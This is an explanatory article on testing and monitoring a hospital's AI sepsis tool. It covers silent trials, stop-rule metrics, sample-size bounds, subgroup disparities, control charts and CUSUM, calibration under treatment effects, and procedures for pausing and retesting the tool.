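In a silent trial, the tool and its rules run on live data, but clinicians don't see the output. This can expose problems that a replay would miss. *The silent trial* describes a model that predicts kidney obstruction in infants. Its AUC fell from 0.90 to 0.50, no better than chance, when the researchers tried it silently on new patients. They found that the infants' ages, the side of the obstructed kidney and the image format had shifted. After they corrected for these shifts, the AUC was between 0.85 and 0.91 in two further silent data sets.

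A silent trial also tests whether the software runs at all. In *STEP*, Campanella, Croken and colleagues (2026) describe a system they have used at three institutions to run silent trials of AI that reads pathology slides. They note that the software may not identify an eligible patient, a slide may be unavailable, the computing job may fail, or the result may arrive too late to be useful. The sepsis tool's log should likewise record, for every recommendation, whether each rule ran and how long it took.

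Dutta, McMurry and colleagues ran a silent trial of version 2 of Epic's sepsis model, the successor to the one that missed two-thirds of patients at one centre. The trial covered 198,494 hospital visits in the Mass General Brigham system (*Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, 2026). The model scored adult patients every 15 minutes, and the record system stored the scores without showing them to clinicians, so the hospitals could measure its performance before any alerts interrupted staff. At the threshold that best balanced missed cases against false alarms, the model identified 82% of patients with sepsis. It also flagged 21% of all visits, and only about one in nine of the flagged patients had sepsis.

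Language models need the same test. *An agentic AI system enhances clinical detection of immune-related adverse events* (Gallifant, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that searches clinical notes for side effects of cancer immunotherapy. The researchers measured its performance by F1, a score from 0 to 1 that falls with both false alarms and missed events. The system scored 0.92 for detecting current side effects in older notes. In a three-month silent trial on 884 new notes, it scored 0.72 on a broader measure that also covered the cause of the side effect and the clinician's certainty. The two scores are not strictly comparable, but the researchers expected a drop because the patients and the style of the notes had changed.

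Few silent trials check as much as they could. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* found 75 published between 2015 and 2025. Most reported technical measures such as AUC, and far fewer compared the outputs with what clinicians found in the same patients. The review found no formal guidelines for such trials, though Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* says an international project called CANAIRI is writing some.

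If the sepsis tool is already in use and only the rules are new, clinicians will still see its recommendations during the trial. A silent rule may then detect a real danger to a patient. Before the trial starts, the hospital should name someone who will receive these cases and warn the ward.

Clinicians don't see the system's output in a silent trial, so the trial cannot show how they would respond to a stop or what a hazardous recommendation would have done to the patient. Someone has to judge the effect on the patient from the record.

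### Who decides that a recommendation was hazardous

A written definition makes the judgement consistent, but the choice of definition can change the result. Dutta and colleagues applied three established definitions of sepsis to the same visits and found sepsis in 2.9%, 2.0% and 1.2% of them. The same model's AUC ranged from 0.85 to 0.94 depending on the definition. If a hospital counts "no treatment advised for a patient with sepsis" as a hazard, changing the definition could more than double the number of hazards it counts. Definitions that a computer can apply are also imperfect. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* notes that the definition most common in research does not fully agree with physicians' review of the records, which the paper treats as the standard.

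Physicians' review is also imperfect, because people who read the same record often disagree. Gallifant and colleagues asked 17 research staff to grade side effects described in 20 notes. On a scale from 0 (chance agreement) to 1 (perfect agreement), their agreement was 0.22 on one set of notes and 0.51 on the other. With the AI system's help, it rose to 0.82 and 0.85. But the accuracy of their grades did not clearly improve, which suggests that some of them relied more on the AI than on the evidence.

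For the sepsis tool, two clinicians who treat sepsis could review each case separately, and a pharmacist could answer questions about drugs. The reviewers should see only what was in the record at the time. They should not see the model's confidence, whether a rule fired or what happened to the patient later, since a bad outcome can make a reasonable recommendation look reckless. The people who wrote the rules should not be reviewers.

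When the two reviewers disagree, a third can decide, but the hospital should keep a record of the disagreement. Suppose the reviewers class 200 recommendations as hazardous, and the rules missed 30 of them (15%). The first two reviewers agreed on 140 of the 200, and the rules missed ten of those (7%). The third reviewer settled the other 60, of which the rules missed 20. The third reviewer also classed 100 disputed recommendations as safe, and the rules had failed to reject 90 of those. If all 100 were hazardous, the rules would have missed 120 of 300 hazards (40%). The hospital should report all three miss rates.

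Persistent disagreement may also mean that the rule is too strict. If experienced clinicians can't agree that a type of recommendation is dangerous, a warning is usually better than a stop.

### Measures for stop rules

The first set of rules for the sepsis tool caught 150 of 200 hazardous recommendations but also stopped 450 safe ones. Suppose the hospital improves the rules and a month-long silent trial gives these results.

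| Recommendations in one month (invented) | Stopped | Issued | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazardous | 170 | 30 | 200 |
| Safe to use | 490 | 9,310 | 9,800 |
| Total | 660 | 9,340 | 10,000 |

Six measures follow from these counts.

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Hazards caught | 170 / 200 | 85% |
| Hazards missed | 30 / 200 | 15% |
| Safe outputs stopped | 490 / 9,800 | 5% |
| Stops that were justified | 170 / 660 | 26% |
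| Coverage | 9,340 / 10,000 | 93.4% |
| Hazards among issued outputs | 30 / 9,340 | 0.32% |

Without the rules, 2% of the recommendations that clinicians saw would be hazardous. The new rules catch 20 more hazards than the first set but also cause 40 more false stops.

A smaller share of stops is justified where hazards are rarer, just as a smaller share of the tool's flags was right on the ward where sepsis was rarer. On a test set of 300 hazardous and 300 safe recommendations, the same rules would make 255 justified stops and 15 false ones, so 94% of the stops would be justified. A supplier could honestly report that figure, but the share would be much lower on a hospital's wards, where hazardous recommendations are rarer than in the test set.

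Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, propose three measures for software that checks other software, such as the vision system of a self-driving car. Safety gain is the hazard that the monitor removes, residual hazard is what remains, and availability cost is the useful work lost. In the simplest version, each is a share of all cases:

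safety gain = 170 / 10,000 = 0.017

residual hazard = 30 / 10,000 = 0.003

availability cost = 490 / 10,000 = 0.049

The first two add up to 0.02, the hazard rate without any rules. Dividing each by 0.02 gives the 85% and 15% in the table. Dividing the availability cost by 0.98, the share of safe recommendations, gives the 5%.

This version assumes that a false stop wastes effort but harms nobody. Guerin and colleagues show how misleading that can be. They simulated 53 drives in which a pedestrian stepped out in front of a car and a monitor could make the car brake. The monitor removed about three-quarters of the hazard, with a 6.5% loss of availability, when judged by how many of the vision system's errors it detected. But it prevented only half of the accidents in the simulation, and it cut driving time by 80% because a single false alarm ended the drive. In another test, a monitor that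 checked possible emergency landing sites for a drone sometimes reduced safety, because it rejected good sites when there was no other safe place to land.

A stop on the sepsis tool can also do harm if it delays treatment. Suppose an issued hazardous recommendation does 1 unit of harm on average and a false stop does d units. The rules then prevent 170 units of harm and cause 490d, so they do more good than harm only if d is below 170/490, or about 0.35. The harm from a false stop that takes two minutes of a doctor's time is far below that limit, but the harm from one that delays antibiotics for hours may not be.

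### How many cases are enough

Finding no missed stops in a test does not mean the rules never miss. If the true miss rate is m, the probability of seeing no misses in n independent hazardous cases is (1 − m)ⁿ. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of m at which this probability falls to 5%:

m = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

The bound is 1% for 300 cases and close to 3/n for larger samples. It is 28% for nine cases, the number in the test of Aletheia's refusal screen. *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (Zhu and Chang, 2026) reports no false detections in 20 components of a simulated system, and gives an upper bound of 13.9% instead of claiming a rate of zero.

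Zhu and Chang's simulation ran almost 3.5 million episodes, but they based the bound on the 20 components because episodes from the same component are not independent. The same problem can arise with the sepsis tool, which may make ten recommendations for one patient in a day. If 300 hazardous recommendations come from 30 patients, the evidence may be closer to 30 cases than to 300.

Missed stops are also hard to find. Reviewers can check all 660 stopped recommendations, but the 30 missed hazards are scattered among 9,340 issued ones. A random sample of 300 issued recommendations would contain about one missed hazard on average, and has a 38% chance of containing none. The hospital can improve its chances by adding a second sample, drawn from patients who later needed adrenaline, moved to intensive care or had their treatment suddenly reversed. It should report the two samples separately,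 because hazards are far more common in the second than among issued recommendations overall.

Testing an individual rule takes even longer. If five of the 200 monthly hazards involve anaphylaxis, collecting 300 such cases would take five years. The hospital can search old records and incident reports, or pool cases with other hospitals that use the same rule. The search must not rely on the data the rule uses. If staff look for penicillin reactions by searching the coded allergy list, they will find only the patients the rule can already detect. They need to search discharge letters and nurses' notes too.

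Invented cases can fill the remaining gaps, but they often make a rule look better than it is. The people who write them usually know how the rule works, and they tend to write tidy records with correct codes and one obvious danger. A real record might say "swelled up after amoxil as a kid" in a note from 2009. It helps if someone who has never seen the rule writes the cases, starting from real notes. The hospital should still report results on real and invented cases separately.

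### How false stops add up

Ten stop rules that each wrongly stop 2% of safe outputs can together stop 18% of them. A committee could easily approve such rules one at a time, because 2% seems harmless. If the rules make their mistakes independently, a safe output gets past all ten with probability 0.98¹⁰, or 82%. If they all make the same mistakes, the total is still 2%, so the hospital has to measure how much its rules overlap.

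Suppose a doctor proposes a sixth rule for the sepsis tool, to reject any recommendation based on a blood pressure reading more than four hours old. In the silent trial, the rule stops 200 recommendations, of which 12 are hazardous. The lactate rule has already caught 11 of those 12, because patients with old blood pressure readings often have old blood tests as well. The new rule would therefore catch only one more hazard while adding, say, 90 false stops.

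The following procedure helps to keep the set of rules small:

1. Run every rule on every recommendation and log all the rules that fire. Software that quits after the first one hides the overlap.
2. For each rule, count the hazards and the false stops that no other rule produced.
3. Compare the harm these hazards would do with the harm from the false stops. A rule that rarely fires may still be worth keeping if it prevents deaths.
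4. If a rule does badly, try narrowing its condition before dropping it.
5. Merge rules that have the same cause and need the same response, so that staff receive one message instead of two.
6. Remove one rule at a time, then count again. If two rules catch the same 11 hazards, neither catches any of them alone, and removing both would release all 11.
7. Test the final set on records from a different period, because the team chose it to suit the records it had.

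Overlap can also confuse staff about the reason for a stop. In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) sort the monitors for an aircraft landing system by the threat each one covers. To keep the categories separate, they count an image as unfamiliar data only if it falls within the system's intended operating conditions. The sepsis tool could do something similar. If a nine-year-old triggers both the age rule and an out-of-distribution detector, the message should give the patient's age as the reason.

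### Stops that fall unevenly on patients

Average test results can hide a group of patients for whom the rules work badly. Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) studied this problem in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, which looks at selective prediction, where a model's least confident outputs are withheld. In one of their five data sets, the task was to detect fluid around the lungs on chest X-rays. Doctors often treat this with a chest tube, so a model can learn to look for the tube. It then does badly on patients who have fluid but no tube, some of whom may be undiagnosed.

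Withholding more outputs raised average accuracy on all five data sets, but it helped the group with the lowest accuracy much less and sometimes lowered that group's accuracy. On the X-rays, the group's accuracy rose at some thresholds and fell at others. In a task about hair colour in photographs, it fell as the model withheld more. In a task about pairs of sentences, withholding half of all outputs raised the lowest group's accuracy from 65% to 75%, but raised the next-lowest group's from 77% to 95%.

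Withholding uncertain outputs can lower accuracy for a group when many of the model's confident outputs for that group are wrong. Suppose the model is right about 60 of 100 patients in the group, and a threshold withholds 30 outputs, 25 of them correct. Only 35 of the remaining 70 are correct, so accuracy drops from 60% to 50%. Jones and colleagues found that withholding helped every group when they trained models to be about equally accurate for all groups. This training requires knowing each patient's group, so only the developer can do it.

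Stop rules can also work unevenly, because they depend on the patient's record and some groups have less complete records. Suppose 980 of the 9,800 safe recommendations are for patients who need an interpreter. Staff ask these patients about allergies less often, so more of their allergy lists are empty, which triggers the anaphylaxis rule. If 147 of the 490 false stops fall on this group, its false stop rate is 15%, compared with 3.9% for everyone else. Testers who looked only at the overall rate of 5% would miss this difference.

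The hospital should therefore calculate missed stops, false stops, coverage and how long patients wait for treatment after a stop for each group. Relevant groupings include age, sex, ethnicity, language, disability and ward. Many groups will be small, so the hospital should also report the upper bounds. When it finds a gap, it should usually fix the cause, in this case by asking about allergies through an interpreter on admission. Exempting the group from the rule would remove the false stops but also the protection.

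### A limited launch

Some problems appear only when clinicians use the rules. In *System-Wide, Electronic Health Record–Based Medication Alerts for Appropriate Prescribing*, Smith, Lanham and colleagues (2024) piloted alerts at Michigan Medicine for two anticoagulants, apixaban and rivaroxaban. An alert appeared when a clinician's prescription of either drug for atrial fibrillation did not follow the label. The alerts relied on the same kind of logic as stop rules, but clinicians could override them.

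Over nine months, the team recorded 243 alerts to 134 clinicians, who changed the prescription after 83 of the alerts (34%). Sixteen alerts (6.6%) were false because the fields that the software could read did not contain the full order. For example, a clinician might select a tablet strength and then type "take a half-tablet twice daily" as free text. The software would read the strength but not the instruction. The same weakness could also cause missed alerts, which the team could not count by reviewing only the alerts that fired.

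The pilot also exposed two design errors, although several clinicians had helped to design the alerts. One alert showed a kidney function figure that differed from the one elsewhere in the record, and a clinician reported it as a mistake. The figure was correct, because the two measures use different formulas, but the team had to add an explanation. Another alert displayed an instruction to remove an interacting drug, itraconazole, but had no button for doing so.

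A limited launch can also reveal practical problems that earlier tests missed. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025) describes how the clinic operator Penda introduced a language model that checks clinicians' decisions. Observers shadowing clinicians found that slow computer systems were delaying the tool's feedback, which nobody had seen in testing. Penda also ran the tool silently for a comparison group of clinicians to see which alerts they would have received. A hospital could do the same by activating its stop rules on two wards, running them silently on two similar wards, and comparing how quickly patients with sepsis receive antibiotics.

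The launch should include nights and weekends, when the people who handle stops are hardest to reach. The hospital should decide in advance which results would end the launch, such as one patient harmed by a delay. A few wards will have very few rare events in a few months. Smith and colleagues prepared 18 possible alerts, and several of the less common ones never fired during the pilot. Almost all the evidence for such rules at launch comes from the earlier tests, so the hospital has to keep checking these rules afterwards.

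Those later checks require a complete record of each stop. At Michigan, when a clinician changed an order in response to an alert, the system did not keep the original order. The team could not confirm that the alert had been right until it changed how the software recorded orders. The sepsis tool should save every rejected recommendation, the data behind it and the stop rules it triggered.

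## Monitoring the rules and pausing the whole tool

A stop rule that passed every test before launch can fail a month later. The supplier may update the model, and even if nobody modifies it, the patients, coding systems and incoming data change, as *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* points out. A hospital therefore has to keep measuring the rules and the tool, and decide in advance which results will make it switch the tool off.

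### What to track

Most of the measurements come from the log of stops and rejected recommendations. Almost every change in these measurements could have a harmless or a worrying explanation.

| Change | Harmless explanation | Worrying explanation |
|---|---|---|
| A rule fires less often | Staff have fixed the problem it detects | The rule no longer receives the data it needs |
| A rule fires more often | The ward has more patients of that kind | A code or unit has changed |
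| More inputs are missing | Patients are healthier and need fewer tests | A connection has failed |
| More overrides | Specialists have cleared more patients | The rule is too strict, or overriding it has become a habit |
| More patients have alerts | Patients are sicker | The model misreads a new kind of patient |
| Fewer patients have the predicted illness | Treatment is working | The model overestimates risk |

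A rule that never fires may be broken. If recorded anaphylaxis normally stops five of the sepsis tool's recommendations a month, the probability of a month with none by chance is e⁻⁵, or about 1 in 150, so someone should check the rule at once. A rule that normally fires once every two months still has a 5% chance of not firing for six months, so waiting for a suspicious gap would take far too long.

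Testing the rule directly is quicker. Laboratories run control materials through their analysers, and a hospital can do something similar with an invented patient. Each morning, the live system processes a patient with a recorded anaphylactic reaction to penicillin, and the software must reject a recommendation for penicillin and page a test phone. This checks the connections as well as the code. It won't reveal a penicillin brand missing from the pharmacy's list unless the test uses that brand.

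Clinicians' reasons for overriding a rule are usually more informative than the number of overrides. If an allergy specialist had already cleared most of the patients, the rule is probably failing to read a valid exception. If clinicians mostly write that the patient couldn't wait, the fallback is too slow. *Performance of predictive AI-based clinical decision support systems across clinical domains*, a systematic review of 50 studies, found only four that reported how often clinicians overrode alerts, with rates from 12% to 38%. A former chief medical officer at Healthdirect Australia told Pulse+IT that feedback from clinicians' overrides was among the most valuable safeguards for its AI triage.

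The log doesn't record missed stops, so the hospital has to keep reviewing a random sample of issued recommendations to find them. At the rate found in the silent trial, a sample of 100 a month would contain about four missed hazards a year. That is enough to notice a large increase, but a doubling could easily be mistaken for chance variation.

*Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology* warns that a system may stay accurate overall while it deteriorates in one hospital or with one generation of equipment. The hospital should therefore keep breaking the figures down by ward and patient group, as it did in testing. It should also track how staff use the tool, because every technical measurement may look normal even if doctors begin using the sepsis tool in the maternity unit. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* treats staff use as a separate area of monitoring, alongside technical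 and clinical measures.

### The Epic sepsis model in spring 2020

Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, counted alerts from Epic's sepsis model before and during the first wave of COVID-19. The hospitals belonged to four health systems, including the University of Michigan. The team lined up each hospital's records by the date of its first COVID-19 case and counted at most one alert per patient per day.

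In the three weeks after the first COVID-19 case, the share of patients with an alert on a given day rose from 9% to 21%, while the number of inpatients fell by 35%. Nurses at Michigan complained of too many alerts, and the university paused them in April 2020, between three and four weeks after its first COVID-19 admission.

A control chart might have given an earlier warning. It plots a measurement over time and signals when the measurement crosses a limit that chance alone would rarely exceed. For a share p among n patients, the usual upper limit is three standard errors above the baseline:

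p + 3 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

In the eight weeks before the first case, the share averaged 9.0%. With 8,593 patients, the limit is 0.09 + 3 × √(0.09 × 0.91/8,593), or 9.9%. The next table shows the same calculation for each week of the published data.

| Week starting, days after first case | Inpatients (daily average) | Alerts a day | Share with alerts | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −7 | 10,189 | 894 | 8.8% | 9.9% |
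| 0 | 9,830 | 921 | 9.4% | 9.9% |
| 7 | 8,593 | 911 | 10.6% | 9.9% |
| 14 | 6,861 | 1,042 | 15.2% | 10.0% |
| 21 | 6,634 | 1,363 | 20.5% | 10.1% |
| 28 | 6,475 | 1,478 | 22.8% | 10.1% |

The chart signals in the week starting on day 7. A hospital that updated it weekly would have seen the signal by day 14, at least a week before Michigan's pause. The result doesn't depend on the exact limit. Before the pandemic, the weekly share varied somewhat more than the formula assumes, but a limit based on that variation would be 10.3%, still below 10.6%.

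When the chart signalled, there were 911 alerts a day, slightly below the pre-pandemic average of 921. The share had risen because hospitals had cancelled elective surgery and the healthier patients were gone. A chart of the number of alerts, with a limit of about 1,012 a day, would have signalled a week later. Together, the two charts would have shown that the patients changed first and the nurses' workload grew afterwards.

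Neither chart measures accuracy, and Wong and colleagues did not measure it either. Many of the extra alerts may have been correct, because the remaining patients were sicker. Wong and colleagues add that even accurate alerts may have been of limited use, since many hospitals designed their response to sepsis around bacterial infections. A signal like this justifies reading a sample of recent alerts the same day, but it doesn't prove the model has failed.

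Pooling the hospitals also makes the warning appear earlier than most of them would have seen it. The limit for a hospital with 500 inpatients would be 12.8%, so one that followed the average exactly would have crossed it a week later. Smaller hospitals varied more in how their alerts changed.

### Small changes and repeated checks

A three-standard-error limit suits sudden changes, but it can take months to detect a small, lasting one. A cumulative sum, or CUSUM, adds up the weekly excesses instead of judging each week alone:

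Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + xₜ − μ − k)

Here xₜ is this week's count, μ is the usual count, and k is an allowance for ordinary variation. The sum can't fall below zero, so a long run of good weeks doesn't hide a later problem. The chart signals when S exceeds a limit h.

The sepsis tool's rules stop about 165 of 2,500 recommendations a week, with a standard deviation of 12.4. After a change in the laboratory's software, the average rises to 185. With k at half a standard deviation (6.2), a typical week adds 185 − 165 − 6.2, or 13.8, to the sum. The sum reaches 69 in the fifth week and crosses a limit of 62. Standard approximations give the following averages.

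| Method | Delay in detecting the rise | Time between false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Weekly chart, limit of three standard errors | 11 weeks | 14 years |
| CUSUM, h = 62 | 5 weeks | 18 years |
| CUSUM, h = 37 | 3 weeks | 2 years |

A lower limit detects the rise sooner but produces more false alarms. False alarms also become more frequent as a hospital adds charts. A hospital with 40 independent weekly charts, covering several rules, wards and patient groups, would get a false alarm about every four months even with the three-standard-error limit.

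*KAISEN* (2026), which presents an auditing method for clinical risk models, measured the same trade-off in 48 simulated runs covering 16 diseases, with one artificial shift in each run. With a limit of four standard deviations, CUSUM detected 41 of the 48 shifts after an average of 1.5 monitoring periods, but produced 59 false alarms. With a limit of eight, it detected 38 after an average of 2.9 periods, with 11 false alarms. Even at the lower limit, most runs had none, so a few unstable baselines probably caused most of the false alarms. A hospital could look for that instability during a silent trial, before choosing a limit.

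Repeating an ordinary statistical test also raises the chance of a false alarm. A test with a 5% false alarm rate, run on fresh data every week, has a 93% chance of at least one false alarm in a year. Anytime-valid tests limit the total chance of a false alarm, however often staff check the data.

Such a test can keep a running score that starts at 1. To check whether patients given a 20% risk really have a 30% risk, the test multiplies the score by 0.3/0.2 = 1.5 for each patient who develops sepsis and by 0.7/0.8 = 0.875 for each who doesn't. If 20% is correct, the average multiplier is 1, and the probability that the score ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. If the true risk is 30%, the score typically reaches 20 after a little over 100 patients.

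*When Your Model Stops Working* (2026) applies this kind of guarantee to calibration, using a method called PITMonitor. In a test where drift began in part of the data and then spread, PITMonitor detected it 96.2% of the time but took 1,919 observations on average. A hospital that scores 10,000 cases a month would collect that many in six days, while a clinic that scores 200 would need almost ten months. PITMonitor is also insensitive just after it starts, when a new tool most needs watching, so staff should review more cases by hand in the first weeks.

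*A grouped calibration test for logistic regression* (2026) offers a simpler periodic check. The test sorts patients into fixed risk groups and keeps four running totals for each: the number of patients, the observed events, the expected events and the expected variance. If 400 patients have a predicted risk of 10%, about 40 should have the event, with a standard deviation of 6. If 61 do, that is 3.5 standard deviations above the expected number. In simulations with ten groups, the test's false alarm rate stayed close to the intended 5%, and after 2,000 patients it detected a model with moderately exaggerated predictions 99% of the time.

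The totals should restart every month or quarter. Otherwise, two good years of data could mask a bad month. But every restart brings a new 5% chance of a false alarm, so the chance of at least one false alarm over 12 monthly tests is 46%.

### Why a useful tool can look wrong

Calibration checks compare predictions with outcomes, but clinicians change the outcomes when they act on the predictions. If the sepsis tool correctly warns that a patient will deteriorate and a doctor prevents it, the record shows a false alarm, so more effective treatment makes the tool look less accurate.

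In this invented example, a tool flags 100 patients as likely to deteriorate. Doctors treat 80% of those who look severely ill and half of the others, and treatment prevents three-quarters of the deteriorations.

| | Severe | Mild | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged patients | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| Would deteriorate without treatment | 45 | 8 | 53 |
| Left untreated | 12 | 20 | 32 |
| Untreated and deteriorate | 9 | 4 | 13 |
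| Treated but deteriorate anyway | 9 | 1 | 10 |

Without treatment, 53% of the flagged patients would have deteriorated. The record shows only 23 deteriorations, so the tool seems right 23% of the time. Counting only untreated patients gives 13 out of 32, or 41%, which is still too low because doctors left mostly mild cases untreated.

*Designing monitoring strategies for deployed machine learning algorithms* (2023) describes how this bias can raise or lower a tool's apparent accuracy and so trigger too many alarms or too few. One of its remedies is inverse probability weighting, which counts each untreated patient more than once to represent similar patients who were treated. Doctors left one in five severe patients and half of the mild patients untreated, so each untreated severe patient counts five times and each untreated mild patient counts twice. The weighted total is 9 × 5 + 4 × 2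 = 53 deteriorations among 12 × 5 + 20 × 2 = 100 patients, which recovers the correct 53%. A CUSUM can then track the weighted figures.

The method requires the hospital to know how likely each patient was to be treated. Random assignment would provide those probabilities, but no hospital could randomly withhold antibiotics from patients who probably have sepsis. Instead, researchers study which patients clinicians treat while using the tool normally after launch, and monitoring begins only when that study ends.

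Even then, the record must contain everything that influenced the doctors' decisions, and some patients of every kind must go untreated. Sepsis fits these conditions poorly. Doctors may act on a patient's appearance, which nobody records. And if they treat 99% of severe cases, each untreated patient has to represent 100 patients with severe cases.

An earlier paper, *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms* (2022), adapts CUSUM to the same problem by assuming either that the record explains who receives treatment, as before, or that the bias from treatment stays constant over time. If the bias is constant, the outcomes don't show how accurate the tool is, but a change in them can still show that something has shifted. In simulations, the method reached its target false alarm rate of 10% only when it had enough data unaffected by the change. A new treatment guideline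 would break the assumption of constant bias, and the chart might then signal a change even though the model was as good as before.

The supplier should not retrain the model on the uncorrected outcomes either. The new version would learn that patients with these findings rarely deteriorate and give them lower scores, the same mistake the pneumonia model made about asthma.

The benefit of a stop rule is hard to measure. When a rule blocks penicillin for an allergic patient, no reaction follows, and the record doesn't show that the rule prevented one. Comparing patients whose recommendations were blocked with everyone else is also misleading. For example, if a rule blocks recommendations based on an old lactate result, those patients may do well because they looked healthy and nobody saw a reason to repeat the test.

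For most hospitals, continuing the case reviews from the silent trial is more reliable than tracking outcomes. Outcomes are still useful for detecting delays. If patients wait longer for antibiotics after a stop than similar patients did before the rule existed, the fallback needs attention even if every stop was justified.

### A rule for pausing the tool

*Clinical Harness for Governable Medical AI Skill Ecosystems* (2026) recommends that hospitals decide in advance what would trigger a tool's suspension, and name both a clinical and a technical owner. For the sepsis tool, such a plan might look like this.

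| Trigger (invented) | Response | Who decides | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| The stop rules fail to run, or the daily test patient gets a penicillin | Switch off all recommendations | The software does it automatically | Immediately |
| A patient suffers serious harm after staff follow a recommendation | Pause the tool across the hospital | Clinical safety officer on call | 1 hour |
| Nurses report that they can't keep up with alerts | Pause alerts on that ward | Senior nurse on duty | Same shift |
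| A control chart crosses its limit | Read 30 recent cases, then continue, restrict or pause | Lead doctor for sepsis | 1 working day |

If the stop rules fail, the hospital should pause the tool without discussion, because the software can detect the failure with certainty and every hour of delay matters. The rules reject 170 hazardous recommendations a month, nearly six a day. If they failed on a Friday evening and the hospital waited for a Monday meeting, about 15 more hazardous recommendations would reach clinicians.

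A chart signal is weaker evidence, so a person should look at the cases before deciding whether to pause the tool. If the lead doctor hasn't decided within one working day, the tool should pause by default. Otherwise, a busy doctor could keep a failing tool running by not answering.

Staff also need to know who has authority to act. In Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026), Marcus Schabacker, head of the US patient-safety nonprofit ECRI, urges hospitals to settle this before they introduce a tool. The article separates three powers: overriding the tool at once, suspending it across a unit, and deciding that it is safe to bring back. For example, a night nurse may reasonably be allowed to suspend alerts on one ward but not to restart them.

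The hospital could pause the tool only on the affected wards. It could also keep the tool running during the pause with its recommendations hidden from clinicians, which would give reviewers the data they need to decide whether to restart it.

Patients still need sepsis checks while the tool is off. Before the pause takes effect, or at the same moment if it is automatic, the software should notify every affected ward that the tool is being paused and that nurses must begin the manual sepsis assessment. It should also remove the old scores from patient lists, since a low score from yesterday could reassure staff about a patient who is now deteriorating.

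A written fallback doesn't help if staff can't carry it out. Nurses who have relied on the tool for two years may never have completed a manual assessment, and the hospital may have reduced staffing since introducing the tool. To check for these problems, the hospital could run a drill in which it hides the scores from nurses on one ward for an afternoon, while a doctor monitors the scores for safety, and counts how many patients the nurses assess on time.

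Pausing a useful tool can also delay treatment. If the tool leads to earlier treatment for ten patients a week, a four-week pause delays treatment for 40. This is a reason to finish the review quickly and to set chart limits high enough that false alarms don't pause the tool every few months.

Even if complaints have stopped, the hospital should restart the tool only after explaining what went wrong and showing that the corrected tool passes the tests used before launch and meets preset targets in a new silent trial. Someone outside the team that runs the tool should approve the restart, as the ethics board does in the South Korean voice-coaching trial. The tool can then return to one or two wards before the rest.

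Sometimes a chart signals because the patients have changed permanently, not because something is broken. The share of patients with sepsis alerts in the 24 hospitals was still 23% five weeks after the first COVID-19 case, so a chart with the old 9% baseline would have signalled every week. The hospital then needs a new baseline, but only after reviewers have confirmed that the tool works for the new patients, because resetting the chart just to silence it would make any fault look normal.

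### Retesting after an update

*Operationalizing AI-Enabled Cardiovascular Biomarkers* recommends reassessment after a new model version, a change to the data feed, new equipment or a redesigned workflow. It also advises hospitals to keep their own record of which version is running, even if the supplier provides the updates. Without that record, a hospital that sees a jump in a monitoring chart on 3 March can't tell whether the supplier changed the model the day before.

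The rules need retesting after an update to the model or the record system, even if the update didn't change them. For example, a new version of the sepsis model may start recommending a penicillin brand that is missing from the pharmacy's list, or an update to the record system may rename the field that holds allergies.

The hospital can keep a fixed set of, say, 500 past cases and run them through the old and new versions. Most results should be identical, and a clinician can read every case where the recommendation or the stop changed. The hospital should then repeat the unit tests and the corrupted-input tests, and run the new version silently on live data. If an urgent security fix doesn't allow time for a long silent trial, the hospital can pause the tool or install the fix and review live cases more closely.

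The monitoring software can change too. Some hospitals and suppliers use one language model to grade the output of another, because clinicians can't read every note. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (Abou Mrad, Conti and colleagues, 2026) calls the grading model an AI judge, and warns that a supplier's update creates a new judge even if the product keeps its name. The paper cites an audit of three commercial note-writing tools in which changing only the judge's instructions raised the share of suspected errors it confirmed from 9.3% to 79%. On a control chart, this would look like a sudden, steep drop in note quality, although the notes were the same.

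Across eight designs, AI judges detected added or altered facts well but were little better than chance at detecting that a fact had been removed from a note. A judge might therefore approve discharge instructions that leave out when to call an ambulance. Abou Mrad and colleagues recommend having the judge regrade a fixed set of cases that clinicians have already labelled, to reveal changes in its grading. They also want clinicians to review random cases that the judge did not flag, without seeing its verdict.

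### Practice in 2026

Some hospitals now plan how to switch off an AI tool before they launch it. *The AI 'kill switch' is becoming a design requirement at health systems* (Bruce, 2026) attributes this to Hasan Ahmad of Parkview Health and other hospital technology leaders. Their accounts come from a few organisations and don't show how common the practice is.

Few published studies describe continued oversight of clinical AI after deployment. *AI Deployment Ends Clinician Safety Oversight* (Yesil, 2026) summarises an unnamed review of 12 deployment studies. Nearly all the projects involved clinicians in development and testing, but none reported a formal way for clinicians to keep overseeing the tool afterwards. Some of the hospitals may have had arrangements that the studies left out, so the paper's title claims more than the review can show. *Clinical AI Beyond Development* (El Arab, Mustafa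 and colleagues, 2026) looked more broadly and found only 18 relevant studies. Few of them monitored a tool in live use, and those were mostly from wealthy countries and from radiology. The review found monitoring more useful when the hospital had linked it to a way of correcting problems.

Unclear responsibility is one likely reason for the gap. *Beyond the algorithm* (Agyei, 2026) uses the term "accountability vacuum" for cases where nobody has clearly been given the job of monitoring or correcting a clinical AI system, and counts the Epic sepsis model among them. *End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians* (2026) describes one exception, a system that continuously combines clinicians' feedback, technical monitoring and controlled experiments for an AI agent inside a health record, and notes that such working examples remain rare.

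Pooling reports from several hospitals can reveal a pattern in rare failures that a single hospital might see once and take for bad luck. In August 2026, ECRI expanded its Problem Reporting Network to cover errors and near misses involving AI (ECRI, 2026). The free, confidential service has collected reports of device problems since 1972. ECRI investigates each report, tells the sender what it found, and warns hospitals, manufacturers and regulators when it identifies a hazard. According to Health Data Management, by November the network had begun to receive AI reports, and ECRI had an FDA contract to help develop a way to measure how AI devices perform in hospitals over time.

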